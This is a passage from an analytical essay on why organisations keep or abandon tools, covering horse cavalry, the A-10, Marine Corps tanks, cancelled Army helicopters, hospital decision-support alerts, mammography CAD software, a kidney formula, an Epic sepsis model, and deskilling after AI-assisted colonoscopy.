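In 1958, the American defence scholar Edward Katzenbach made horse cavalry a standard example of armed forces clinging to an obsolete weapon. Rifles and machine guns had made mounted charges extremely dangerous, yet several armies still had horse cavalry in the 1930s. Katzenbach thought that sentiment and a way of life built around the horse were major reasons they kept it.

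Some evidence from the cavalry fits the view that occupational identity makes a weapon harder to give up. In 1936, Britain's war minister, Duff Cooper, compared asking cavalrymen to give up their horses to asking a great violinist to throw away his violin and take up the gramophone. In the United States, Major General John Herr, who became chief of cavalry in 1938, accepted mechanised units but would not give up horse regiments to create them. In July 1940, the Army set up a separate Armored Force outside his control, and in 1942 it abolished his post. The Long Riders Guild Academic Foundation, which is sympathetic to Herr, says his broken relationship with the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, kept capable horse units from contributing to victory in the war. While librarians who had dismissed internet search eventually rebuilt their occupation around it, Herr's defence of the horse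 helped lose the cavalry control of the machines that replaced it.

But cavalrymen had practical objections too. According to the U.S. Army's *From Horses to Tanks*, they saw the tank as a "deaf and blind" machine, and early tanks did break down often and give their crews a poor view. The article also quotes Katzenbach himself as saying that American cavalry were really mounted infantry, who rode into action and then fought on foot. Their horses were mainly transport, so the case for replacing them depended less on the danger of charging a machine gun than on whether vehicles could cross the same ground as reliably. That case changed as vehicles improved.

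Later historians have challenged the view that cavalrymen were stubborn, especially in Britain. David French argued in 2003 that cavalry officers' conservatism was not the main reason the British army mechanised slowly, because the army also lacked money and suitable vehicles. In 2007, Gervase Phillips called cavalry a "scapegoat arm" that historians had blamed too readily. By the outbreak of war in 1939, Britain had mechanised nearly all its regular cavalry regiments.

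British cavalry regiments that changed to vehicles kept their names and traditions. The 11th Hussars, for example, kept their name when they gave up horses for armoured cars in 1928. A cavalryman who identified with his regiment therefore lost less than one who identified with his horse. This may have made the change easier in Britain, although money and vehicles could be enough to explain it.

### How Congress kept the A-10 flying

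The A-10 is a US attack aircraft from the 1970s, designed for close air support, which means firing on enemies close to friendly troops. The Air Force proposed retiring the whole fleet in its budget request for fiscal year 2015. Roll Call's *Congress Rebuffs Air Force Efforts to Retire A-10 Fleet* (2015) reports that the Air Force wanted to spend the estimated $4 billion in savings on other priorities, such as drones and the new F-35 fighter, and needed the A-10's ground crews for the F-35. The Air Force also argued that the A-10 could not cope with heavily defended airspace.

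Congress refused. Grazier (2022) counts at least five times since 2014 that lawmakers used the annual defence act to protect the aircraft. Grazier advocates for the aircraft at the Project On Government Oversight, a campaign group.

Government auditors' findings supported those who objected to retiring the A-10. GAO's *Force Structure* (2016) found that the Air Force and the Pentagon lacked good information on what would follow from retiring the aircraft. Its pilots were the Air Force's recognised experts in close air support, and they also did other jobs that commanders' plans relied on. GAO also judged the estimate of savings against its standards for such work. According to Defense One's *Air Force, Pentagon Have More Work to Do Before Ditching the A-10* (2016), GAO found the estimate partly comprehensive, minimally documented, minimally accurate and not credible.

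GAO's *What's in the Air Force A-10's Future* (2017) accepts that every aircraft eventually outlives its usefulness, but recommends that the Air Force identify and address the gaps that retiring the A-10 would leave before trying again to retire it. According to Defense News' *GAO* (2016), the Air Force had already replied that its leaders didn't need to gather more information to understand the full effects.

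Congress later allowed some cuts, which encouraged the Air Force to propose retiring all 162 remaining A-10s in 2026, three years earlier than planned (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *In Defense Bill, Congress Rejects Bid to Retire A-10s, F-15Es*). Lawmakers instead required it to keep at least 103 through September 2026. Then the United States went to war with Iran, and A-10s attacked Iranian boats and helped rescue two airmen whose fighter had been shot down. The Air Force postponed the final retirement to 2030.

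The Air Force went on dismantling what the A-10 needs, however. It had closed the aircraft's maintenance depot in February 2026 and graduated its last class of new pilots in April. In September, airmen at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada saluted as the base's last A-10 left after five decades there (Stassis, 2026, *Nellis Air Force Base says goodbye to last A-10 Thunderbolt II*). The BRRRRT Act, a bill from July whose name imitates the sound of the A-10's gun (Scanlon, 2026, *The BRRRRT Act would keep more Warthogs flying*), would make the Air Force keep at least 126 aircraft and rebuild the depot, the pilot training and the weapons course.

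While the depot and the training school were open, Congress could save the A-10 simply by forbidding its retirement. Now that they are closed, it would also have to pay to rebuild both. The Air Force has raised the cost of reinstalling a tool by acting before Congress did.

*Once An A-10 Defender, Senator Now Says It May Be Time* (Newdick, 2026) reports that by December 2026 the Air Force planned to keep three A-10 squadrons, about 54 aircraft, into 2030. Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa, who had once fought to keep the A-10, said that month, "Maybe now we are beyond the use of the A-10." She suggested passing the aircraft to foreign partners, which might recover some of the money already spent on them.

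### Who defended the A-10, and why?

Jobs in lawmakers' districts explain a good deal about who led the defence of the A-10. *2 from Michigan champion the A-10 in Congress* (Michigan Public, 2014) describes two of its main champions, whose state had an A-10 unit at Selfridge. An Arizona congressman introduced the July 2026 bill just after his state lost its A-10 training squadron, and the bill's first supporters included members from Georgia and Missouri, home to the last two A-10 bases. Local interests can also lead lawmakers to support retiring the aircraft. Task & Purpose reported that in 2021 Senator Marco Rubio of Florida urged colleagues to let the Air Force retire A-10s because he didn't want anything to endanger three F-35 squadrons due to go to a base in his state.

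But most members of Congress have no A-10s in their districts, and the aircraft could not have survived for a decade without their votes. Ernst's state had flown F-16s, and the other leader of the July bill represents North Carolina, which has no A-10 base either. Some members may have traded votes to protect their own bases, in which case district interests would explain even these votes. They may also have believed that troops would lose something important.

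Strong evidence supports that last concern. It includes GAO's findings and the fact that, by July 2026, the Air Force had still not named the aircraft that would take over the A-10's rescue and close air support missions. The Air Force was also using A-10s in combat that year. Ernst says she had defended the aircraft because nothing was ready to replace it.

Another part of the explanation is that the Air Force expects to fight opponents with modern air defences, against which a slow, low-flying aircraft like the A-10 would be vulnerable. Soldiers on the ground benefit most from close air support, but the Air Force pays for it. The Army can't easily take over the A-10 because it has long agreed not to operate crewed, fixed-wing combat aircraft (Newdick, 2026, *Congress Throws A-10 Warthog Another Lifeline*). An organisation that pays for a tool but doesn't get most of the benefit may undervalue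 it. The people who benefit may also overvalue a tool that costs them nothing, so knowing who pays and who benefits doesn't settle who was right.

Pilots' attachment to the A-10 is harder to assess. Martha McSally, a retired A-10 pilot, entered Congress in 2015 and became one of the aircraft's most vocal defenders. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Delaying Retirement?* quotes her saying that officials "can no longer deny how invaluable these planes are". Her identity as a pilot was only one possible reason for her support. She also knew more than most of her colleagues about what the aircraft could do, and she represented an Arizona district where an A-10 base provided jobs.

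Serving pilots could not campaign openly. In January 2015, a senior Air Force general, James Post, told a meeting of officers that anyone who passed information to Congress in favour of the A-10 was committing treason. The Air Force later reprimanded him and removed him from his position. The episode suggests that some serving officers were helping the aircraft's defenders, or at least that their leaders thought so. We can't tell from it whether any such officers wanted to protect their way of life or the soldiers who call for their help.

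### How the Marine Corps gave up its tanks

In March 2020, General David Berger, the head of the US Marine Corps, announced that the Corps would get rid of all its tanks. He wanted a lighter force that could fight from ships and coasts, above all in a war with China. About 800 Marines had tank-related jobs, according to Defense News' *New in 2021* (2020).

The Marine Corps gave up its tanks within months. According to *A farewell to armor* in Stars and Stripes, about 200 tanks, recovery vehicles and other pieces of equipment from the West Coast were on their way to Army depots by late July. All three tank battalions had lost their tanks by the end of the summer, and the 2nd Tank Battalion shut down in May 2021 (UPI, 2021). The Corps had owned more than 450 tanks. Marine Corps Systems Command, which manages its equipment, says it passed more than 400 of them to the Army, which could use them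 to modernise its own armoured forces.

The U.S. Marine Corps order *Manpower Force Shaping in Support of Force Design Phase One* (May 2020) allowed the tank crews to apply to join the Army or retrain for another Marine job, and those who had served at least 15 years could retire early. A commander could endorse several Marines' applications to the Army with a single endorsement. Later that year, the Corps also let people end their contracts up to a year early.

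The same order discouraged Marines from waiting. Sergeants and lower ranks would get no more promotions as tank crew after September 2020, and could not extend their contracts without accepting a new job. Some more senior Marines could stay in their old specialty until they qualified for a pension. The Corps would force people into new jobs only from April 2022, and only if voluntary moves were not enough, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Involuntary MOS Reclassifications and Directed Lateral Moves*. Berger promised that nobody who wanted to keep serving would have to leave.

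Together, these measures addressed the risks to people's careers. A young sergeant who wanted promotion had a strong reason to retrain at once, and he didn't have to fear dismissal. Someone close to a pension could retire or serve his remaining time. The promise did not protect against every loss, because a new job might suit someone less well or slow his next promotion.

*As Tank Battalions Shut Down, Dozens of Marines Are Joining the Army* (Harkins, 2021) reports that after about a year, 69 Marines from tank battalions had transferred to the Army, another 259 people had taken new Marine jobs, and 128 had left early. The last two figures include military police and others whose units the redesign also cut. The three groups total 456, about 35% of the roughly 1,300 people who officials had said would need to move. The Corps had therefore given up its tanks much faster than it could find new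 careers for everyone affected.

Tank crewmen could keep their trade by joining the Army or stay Marines by retraining for a new job, so their choice gives some indication of what they identified with. The figure for new jobs also covers other occupations, however, so these totals can't show which option most tank crews preferred. In one reserve company, 39 of about 80 members joined the Idaho Army National Guard, most of them to keep working with tanks. But reservists have homes and civilian jobs nearby, so some may have just wanted a unit close by.

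James Webb, a sergeant and former tank mechanic working in a shop at Camp Lejeune, told his former colleagues, "Don't base your whole Marine Corps experience on your MOS" (their military job). He was encouraging them to identify as Marines, an identity that would survive the change. We can't tell from his advice how many tankers agreed with him.

### Why retired generals objected

The loudest opposition came from retired Marines, who would lose neither pay nor promotion. Marine Corps Times' *First to fight* (2022) quotes the retired general Paul Van Riper as saying of Berger, "I know of no retired four star who supports the commandant." Van Riper belonged to a group of retired Marines who called themselves Chowder II, after officers who had defended the Corps against cuts in the 1940s.

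Two other members, John Sheehan and James Amos, set out the group's case in The National Interest's *Former Marine Generals*. They objected to the loss of tanks and to other changes, including cuts to artillery, aircraft and infantry. They argued that giving up weapons to pay for new ones would leave gaps of two to seven years or more before the replacements were ready. They contrasted this with the switch to the V-22 aircraft, when the Corps retired its older helicopters only as V-22s became available. They also complained that small groups had planned the redesign outside the usual process for testing new ideas, and that some officers had been required to sign non-disclosure agreements.

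Sheehan and Amos were also defending an idea of what a Marine is. They wrote that the new focus was on specialists who watch screens and fire missiles at distant targets, and objected that "This is not who we are." Sheehan had been an infantry officer and Amos a pilot, so neither was protecting his own skill with tanks, and if identity moved them, it was their identity as Marines.

One of their arguments gives some support to that reading. They criticised the new missile units for duplicating what the Army could do, but Marine tanks also duplicated a much larger Army capability. Their answer was that Marines train to use infantry, artillery, tanks and aircraft together and might have to fight before the Army arrives. Whether this justifies keeping tanks depends on which wars the Corps should expect. Someone can have a sincere view on that and also be upset at how the Corps is changing.

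In *Marine Force Design*, Robert Work (2023), a former deputy defence secretary, defends a plan that cut the Marine Corps' cannon artillery, even though he was a Marine artillery officer for 27 years. He says that five of the Corps' seven infantry regiments would keep their traditional structure, and that Congress rejected the critics' arguments after more than 400 meetings and briefings. Work is not a neutral source, and he guesses that the critics' group had fewer than 30 dedicated members, whereas Sheehan and Amos claim hundreds. But his support for the cuts is evidence that long service in a threatened specialty doesn't always make someone defend it.

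Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 renewed the argument about tanks. The Marine Corps updated its plans but did not reconsider its decision to give up tanks, according to Shephard Media's *USMC to revise Force Design 2030 but MBT removal plans remain unchanged*.

### Two helicopters that never entered service

The US Army has twice spent billions of dollars on a new scout helicopter and then cancelled it before training any units to use it, first with the Comanche and later with the Future Attack Reconnaissance Aircraft (FARA).

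| | Comanche | FARA |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled | February 2004 | February 2024 |
| Spent by then | About $6.9 billion | About $2 billion |
| Progress | Two prototypes had flown | Two companies had built competing prototypes, but neither had flown |
| The Army's main reasons | New threats to helicopters, the growing use of drones, and better uses for the money | Drones and satellites could do more of the scouting, and more cheaply, as the war in Ukraine suggested |

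The Army had planned to spend $14.6 billion on 121 Comanches by 2011, or about $120 million each. It proposed instead to use the money to buy almost 800 other aircraft and upgrade about 1,400 more. The Army was right to leave the $6.9 billion it had already spent out of that comparison.

Critics of the cancellations included politicians from Connecticut, where Sikorsky, a contractor on both programmes, builds helicopters. But Congress let both programmes end, and Army pilots mounted no campaign comparable to the one for the A-10. In both cases, the Army also had other work for the companies. After cancelling the Comanche, it bought and upgraded other helicopters made by Sikorsky and Boeing, the Comanche's developers. When it dropped FARA, it promised to keep buying Sikorsky's Black Hawk, and Bell, the other finalist, already had the contract for the Black Hawk's eventual successor.

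A new chief of staff had taken over the Army a few months before each cancellation. This fits the evidence on escalation, which suggests that a successor finds it easier to drop a project than the person who started it does. But new chiefs tend to review big programmes, so the timing could also reflect routine. The Comanche had also been in development for about two decades by then, so earlier leaders may have kept it going because of what they had spent.

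Pilots resisted little, as one would expect if skill and identity matter. But ending a programme this early also takes away no capability the Army already has and moves no squadron out of a base. Usefulness or local jobs could therefore explain the fate of the two helicopters just as well.

### Why the tanks went quickly and the A-10 did not

The immediate reason is that Congress repeatedly made it illegal to retire the A-10s and never did the same for Marine tanks. Work notes that the law requires the Corps to have at least three divisions and three air wings, a requirement it could meet without tanks. Lawmakers could have set a minimum number of tanks, as they did for A-10s, but the retired generals failed to persuade them.

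Local jobs probably had something to do with it. The two full-time tank battalions were on large Marine bases that had plenty of other work, and most of their members could find another job in the Corps. An A-10 squadron can be the main reason a base exists, and lawmakers are so reluctant to lose bases that Congress has sometimes handed closure decisions to independent commissions. If jobs are the reason, lawmakers should lose interest in the A-10 once their base gets another aircraft. Michigan will be a test of this, because the Air Force has chosen Selfridge to receive new F-15EX fighters.

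The Army still had tanks that it could send to help Marines, though perhaps not quickly. But no other US service flies the A-10, and the Air Force had not shown that its other aircraft could do all of the A-10's jobs. The Marine Corps' tanks also mainly protected its own people, and it could spend the savings from giving them up on itself. Lawmakers may have trusted it to judge that loss more than they trusted the Air Force to judge a loss to Army soldiers.

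Occupational identity explains much less of the difference, because both weapons had proud communities. The Marines' defenders included several retired four-star generals, and they still lost. Serving Marines and pilots had to follow orders, as did the Pentagon staff who lost Claude in 2026, so their feelings, however strong, may have had little effect on the speed of withdrawal. Identity could still affect who leaves, how well people work afterwards and whether they help outsiders oppose the decision.

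Speed may have protected the Marines' decision to give up tanks. Once the tanks were in Army depots and their crews had begun to retrain, anyone who wanted them back had to propose rebuilding the units. The Air Force reached that stage with the A-10 only in 2026, after more than ten years in which Congress could block the retirement with a sentence in an annual act. But acting fast also makes a mistake harder to correct. If the retired generals turn out to be right about the need for tanks, the Marines' quick withdrawal will have done more harm than a slower one.

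Neither a trained community nor heavy past spending always prevents a withdrawal. The Marine Corps took tanks away from a trained community in a few months, and the Army abandoned a programme after spending $6.9 billion on it. But the A-10 and the tanks differed in their effect on local jobs, the substitutes available, who bore the loss, how well the service had made its case to Congress and how fast it acted. Two outcomes are too few to show how much each difference mattered, and the cavalry and the helicopters add little because they differ from both in still more ways.

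## What happens when hospitals switch off decision-support software?

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians alerts, scores or advice about a patient. Doctors need no training to receive its alerts, whereas pilots and tank crews train for years on their weapons. A typical alert appears when a doctor orders a drug that may interact badly with one the patient already takes. An interruptive alert requires her to respond before she can continue. She can cancel the order or override the alert, which means dismissing it and ordering the drug anyway.

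In *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*, McCoy, Russo and colleagues cite research showing that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of alerts. People who see too many alerts may stop reading them and miss the important ones. Many staff would therefore be glad to see alerts removed, which raises the question of who still objects and why.

### Four health systems that cut their alerts

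In 2020, Vanderbilt University Medical Center asked its staff to review its alerts in a contest called Clickbusters. The 419 alerts appeared about 488,000 times a week, and clinicians accepted them only 1.5% of the time. In return for points, gift cards and a chance to win a golden mouse trophy, 24 people reviewed 84 alerts. They turned off 10, changed 42 and left 32 alone. McCoy and colleagues estimate that this cut the weekly total by about 71,000, or 15%.

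One unnecessary alert about chronic care accounted for more than half of that reduction. Although the volunteers wanted fewer interruptions, they kept 88% of the alerts they reviewed, either unchanged or modified.

In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore switched off all its alerts about drug interactions of intermediate severity and kept those about severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) reports that the share of drug orders that set off an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. Staff cancelled 7.4% of those orders after the change, compared with 5.3% before.

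This increase doesn't show that staff paid more attention. Among orders with only one alert, acceptance of interaction warnings rose from 2.1% to 3.9%. Suppose staff had always accepted 3.9% of the severe warnings and 1.5% of the intermediate ones, which made up about three-quarters of the total. The overall rate before the change would have been

0.75 × 1.5% + 0.25 × 3.9% = 2.1%.

Removing the intermediate warnings would then have raised the rate to 3.9% even if nobody behaved differently. Staff still accepted 7.7% of duplicate-order warnings, and the share of allergy warnings they accepted fell from 21.4% to 17.9%, so there is little sign that they took the remaining alerts more seriously.

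Nurses at Children's Healthcare of Atlanta acted on more alerts after a team there reduced the number they received. A nurse who specialised in computer systems led the work, with help from a doctor and an engineer. According to *A Discount Approach to Reducing Nursing Alert Burden*, nurses received about 532,000 interruptive alerts in the first half of 2022, 309,000 in the second half and 223,000 in the first half of 2023, a fall of 58% in a year. They acted on 7.9% of alerts before the main changes in July 2022 and 16.0% in the six months afterwards. That works out at roughly 42,000 alerts before and 49,000 after. The team had also improved the wording and timing of alerts, which may explain the increase better than the cut does. The lead nurse spent about 50 hours on the project, which by the end of 2022 was saving nurses an estimated 83 hours a month.

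Indiana University Health made the deepest cuts. Relias Media's *Hospital Sharply Reduces CDS Alerts to Address Clinician Concerns* reports that the health system's 16 hospitals generated 2.5 million alerts in May 2017, and that clinicians ignored more than 90% of them. Within eight months, managers had removed over 100 of the rules behind the alerts, and monthly alerts had fallen below 800,000. Jason Schaffer, a doctor who helped lead the work, said his team saw no significant rise in safety events.

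That is reassuring, but a rare harm could be hard to see in totals for 16 hospitals. Managers also removed the rules too quickly to measure the effect of each one. Johns Hopkins did not measure harm to patients.

None of these accounts mentions clinicians fighting to keep an alert they received themselves. However, most come from the people who ran the programmes, and a hospital whose programme failed would have less reason to publish.

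### Why doctors who complained about alerts wanted to keep them

Doctors at Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam often complained that they saw too many alerts about drug interactions. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) interviewed 18 doctors and six hospital pharmacists about whether the hospital could safely turn off each of 24 frequently overridden alerts for everyone.

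There was no alert that all 24 people would have turned off. The closest was a warning about combining insulin with certain beta-blockers, a type of heart drug, which 13 of them would have dropped. Six of the doctors wanted to keep every alert. The groups also differed widely:

| Group (six people each) | Judgments in favour of turning an alert off for everyone |
|---|---|
| Hospital pharmacists | 64 of 144 (44%) |
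| Internal medicine doctors | 42 of 144 (29%) |
| Cardiologists | 34 of 144 (24%) |
| Surgeons | 5 of 144 (3%) |

Some of the doctors who wanted to keep everything said the alerts didn't bother them. Others worried about their colleagues. One cardiologist thought doctors early in their training knew too little to do without alerts. Surgeons said even the senior doctors in their department knew too little about drug interactions.

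Internal medicine doctors and cardiologists regularly measured their patients' blood potassium, so they had less need of a warning that two drugs might raise it. The surgeons admitted they didn't check it regularly, and they wanted the warning.

These doctors were mostly judging whether an alert was useful, often to someone else. A doctor can find an alert annoying and still be right to keep it. Suppose an alert appears 1,000 times a month, takes eight seconds to dismiss and prevents one serious error a year. It uses about 27 hours of staff time to prevent that error, which many hospitals would think worthwhile. If it appeared 100,000 times a month, preventing the same error would take about 2,700 hours.

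Van der Sijs and colleagues thought some of the reasons for turning off alerts were unsafe. Trainees often said they never acted on a particular alert, but they might have been wrong to ignore it. Doctors also wanted to drop warnings they knew by heart, but knowing about an interaction doesn't prevent the many prescribing errors that happen when a busy or distracted doctor fails to do what she intended.

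Agreement was harder because the software only let the hospital turn an alert off for everyone. All six internal medicine doctors agreed that their specialty could do without four of the alerts, and turning those off would have removed about 19% of the alerts they overrode. Software with separate settings for each department would have let the hospital turn those four off for internal medicine and keep them on for the surgeons.

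The pharmacists were the most willing to turn the alerts off, but they didn't receive them while they worked and saw only the ones that doctors had overridden. Irritation alone therefore can't explain who wanted the alerts removed.

### Objections from people who never see the alert

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the University of Rochester Medical Center introduced a red pop-up alert that prompted clinicians to order isolation precautions for any patient with even one possible symptom. It was still appearing about 8,200 times a week in 2022. *Addressing Alert Fatigue by Replacing a Burdensome Interruptive Alert* reports that when the decision-support team proposed retiring the alert, infection-prevention staff objected because they feared that fewer patients would get the right precautions.

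Only 23% of admitted patients with symptoms had precautions ordered under the original alert, and this fell to 14% when the team changed the alert to require two symptoms. In March 2023, the team replaced the alert in hospital wards, emergency departments and urgent care with an order form that added precautions automatically when a doctor ordered a COVID test for a patient with symptoms. The share of patients with precautions rose to 61%. Vaccination rates and the spread of COVID were also changing, so the new form may not account for the whole increase.

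The weekly number of pop-ups fell by more than 80%. The remaining pop-ups were in outpatient clinics, which kept the alert because staff there needed to move possible COVID patients quickly into separate rooms.

At Indiana University Health, the quality and safety teams were nervous about removing alerts. Managers had added many of them after accident investigations, to stop the same accidents happening again. If someone removes an alert and the accident recurs, that person is easy to blame. Removing it may save a few seconds many thousands of times, but that benefit is spread across the whole staff and earns nobody much credit. A safety manager can therefore have a good personal reason to keep an alert that the hospital would be better off without.

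Schaffer's team reassured these managers by first removing about ten rules and reviewing the effects with them for a month. The team then removed rules in larger groups of up to about 30.

Hospitals may also fear lawsuits. Van der Sijs and colleagues note that a patient might sue for negligence if a hospital had turned off a warning that could have prevented the harm.

Some alerts that safety staff might defend don't work properly. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that prompted hospital nurses to arrange suicide assessments. The alert relied on diagnoses such as depression in a patient's general problem list, rather than the reason for admission, and nurses could not act on it directly. Removing it would probably alarm anyone responsible for preventing suicides, who might more readily accept a repaired version.

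### The mammography software that stayed

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and a radiologist decides whether they need follow-up. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first CAD product for mammography in 1998, after promising tests on selected sets of images. CAD performed disappointingly in ordinary practice, but most US clinics kept using it.

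Between 1998 and 2002, seven of 43 mammography facilities in three US states began using CAD. Researchers compared the results at those seven before and after the change:

| Per 1,000 screening mammograms | Before CAD | After CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Judged to need follow-up | 101 | 132 |
| Biopsies | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers detected | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The increases in follow-up and biopsies were too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the difference in cancers detected could have been. The data from after the change included only 156 women with cancer, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

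Researchers later compared 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, about four-fifths of which radiologists had read with CAD. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms both with and without the software. They caught 85.3% of cancers with it and 87.3% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The results were similar when the researchers left out each radiologist's first year with CAD, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain them. The software did help radiologists find more cases of a very early, non-invasive cancer (1.2 per 1,000 rather than 0.9), but some of those cancers would never have caused harm.

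The 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. One possible reason is that radiologists are more likely to overlook a visible cancer if the software hasn't marked it. The researchers were cautious about the lower detection rate with CAD because the comparison covered only some of the radiologists. The mammograms also weren't randomly assigned, so the radiologists may have used CAD on harder cases.

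Even on an optimistic estimate, CAD would help find one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and radiologists would have to pick out the one useful mark among 2,000 to 4,000 false ones.

After these results, researchers in Chicago and Nebraska expected clinics to use CAD less. They randomly sampled 400 of the roughly 8,500 certified US facilities, according to HospiMedica's *Computer-Aided Detection Overused in Mammography Screening* (2017). Radiology Business reports that 91.4% of digital facilities used CAD in 2008, 90.2% in 2011 and 92.3% in 2016. Use had barely changed, and differences this small could easily come from the choice of sample.

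### Did payment, liability or attachment keep CAD in use?

Payment is the best explanation for how fast CAD spread. At first, radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. In 2002, Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for older people, began to pay more for mammograms read with CAD, partly because skilled radiologists were scarce, according to *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*. *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (Rao, Levin and colleagues, 2010) found that by 2008 radiologists were using CAD for about three-quarters of screening mammograms.

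By 2015, Medicare was paying about $7 extra per examination and many private insurers more than $20. A clinic that read 10,000 mammograms a year would have received about $70,000 extra at the lower rate or more than $200,000 at the higher one.

However, clinics were also switching from film to digital mammography, which made CAD easier to use. CAD might therefore have spread without the extra money, though probably more slowly. Rao and colleagues say radiologists embraced CAD to try to find more cancers. They also found that private offices used it only slightly more than hospitals did. One might expect a larger gap if owners' profits were the whole explanation.

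It is less clear why clinics kept CAD after the disappointing results. Insurers were still paying extra for it in 2016, so the survey can't separate the effect of payment from that of habit. In 2017, Medicare began including CAD in the mammogram fee, so a clinic earned the same with or without it. If payment was keeping CAD in use, clinics should have begun to drop it after that. But newer AI products have since started to replace the old software, which makes any change harder to interpret.

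Fear of being sued may have contributed to clinics keeping computer-aided detection (CAD) software. If a radiologist missed a cancer, the patient's lawyer could ask why the clinic had switched off software that might have marked it. But keeping CAD also carries a legal risk, because it can leave evidence that the radiologist saw a mark and dismissed it.

Attachment seems the weakest of the three explanations. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* lists radiologists' unfavourable views of CAD among the barriers to using it. The reasons it gives for using CAD include profit in some settings and the time saved by not having a second radiologist read each mammogram. A clinic that had recently bought the software might still have felt that switching it off would waste the money, as the sunk cost effect predicts.

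But no authority ordered clinics to stop using CAD, so there was little for anyone to resist. Each of the 8,500 facilities could decide for itself, and keeping CAD required no decision. The two to four false marks on each mammogram also take little time to dismiss. CAD may therefore have survived less because it had strong support than because no one had a strong reason to remove it.

### A kidney formula with an official replacement

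Doctors use a blood test to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work, and laboratory software automatically calculates the estimate with a formula. A widely used formula from 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black, so a Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 got 20.9. In the United States, patients can usually start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimate falls to 20, so the multiplier could delay that start for Black patients.

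Some hospitals stopped using the race multiplier on their own, so the same patient could get different results at different hospitals. In September 2021, a task force from the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new formula without race for everyone. The following year, the national transplant network barred transplant programmes from using formulas that included race.

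Deleting the multiplier from the old formula would have been simpler but less accurate. In the researchers' test data, deleting it made the typical estimate for Black patients 7.1 units too low. With the new formula, the typical estimate was 3.6 units too low for Black patients and 3.9 too high for everyone else. Doctors' worries about accuracy were therefore reasonable, since these estimates also affect drug doses.

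Most doctors had to change little. Laboratories updated their software, and test reports still showed a single number. A hospital that adopted the new formula could cite a national recommendation if anyone challenged its results, whereas one that had dropped the multiplier independently had to defend its own judgment.

### A sepsis model that a hospital switched off

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the alerts from a predictive model without such a replacement. The model, made by the health records company Epic, estimated which patients were developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital switched the alerts off because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the model was raising too many false alarms.

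Researchers at the university later found that, before the pandemic, the model had missed 67% of patients with sepsis even though it had raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Because it interrupted staff often and missed so many cases, it may have been unusually easy to give up. Few hospitals have publicly described how they retired a predictive model, so there are few cases to compare it with.

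### Which tools are hard to switch off?

Users have more reason to defend a tool that saves them effort than one that interrupts them. The alerts at these hospitals took seconds of clinicians' time and gave most of them nothing they wanted at that moment. Rochester's order form, by contrast, does part of the doctor's work. If the hospital removed it, doctors would have to remember the precautions and order them separately, so they would probably object more than they did to losing the pop-up. Similarly, many clinicians who lost VistA complained that the new system added steps to their work. By the same reasoning, software that writes a doctor's notes should be harder to withdraw than software that flags possible problems with prescriptions.

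Payment matters most when the organisation that decides whether to keep a tool also earns money from it. While insurers paid extra for computer-aided detection (CAD), a mammography clinic had little financial reason to drop it, whatever its radiologists thought. Hospitals, by contrast, earned nothing extra when a doctor dismissed an alert.

Safety staff who expect to be blamed for any harm that follows a withdrawal may resist it, even when users welcome it. But the Rotterdam pharmacists, who were responsible for drug safety, were the most willing to turn alerts off. They may have felt more confident in judging which alerts were unnecessary, or have seen how often doctors overrode them.

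These cases reveal much less about skill or identity, because dismissing an alert takes no special skill and does not raise anyone's standing among colleagues. They also cannot show how much of the safety staff's resistance comes from fear of blame rather than concern for patients. A hospital could get some idea by asking its safety staff about two alerts that prevent equally serious errors equally often, one that the hospital created after a patient's death and one that came with the software. If they defend the first much more strongly, the likely reason is the hospital's history with it, including the fear of being blamed if another patient died the same way.

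## Can people still do the work once an AI tool is gone?

Doctors who lose an alert about drug interactions can still prescribe drugs, but people who have relied on AI for a year or two may not be able to go back to working unaided. If their skills have faded, they have a good reason to resist withdrawal, and that reason may get stronger the longer they use the tool.

An employer who withdraws an AI tool loses the help it gave, and may also find that staff are worse at the work than before they had it. Call their performance U₀ before the tool arrived, A while they used it and U₁ after they lost it. The drop when the tool goes is

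A − U₁ = (A − U₀) + (U₀ − U₁).

When an AI tool is withdrawn, output can fall both because the tool's benefit is gone and because people have lost skill. Suppose a support team handled 50 cases a day before it had AI, 65 with it and 45 afterwards. It loses 20 cases a day, 15 because the help has gone and 5 because its own skill has faded. A manager who expected the team to return to 50 would overestimate its output by 5 cases a day.

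### Doctors who used AI on some days and not on others

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen, much as the older software did for mammograms.

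Four centres in Poland introduced this software in late 2021, and a trial then switched it on or off according to the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with the 648 that doctors did without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points), and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

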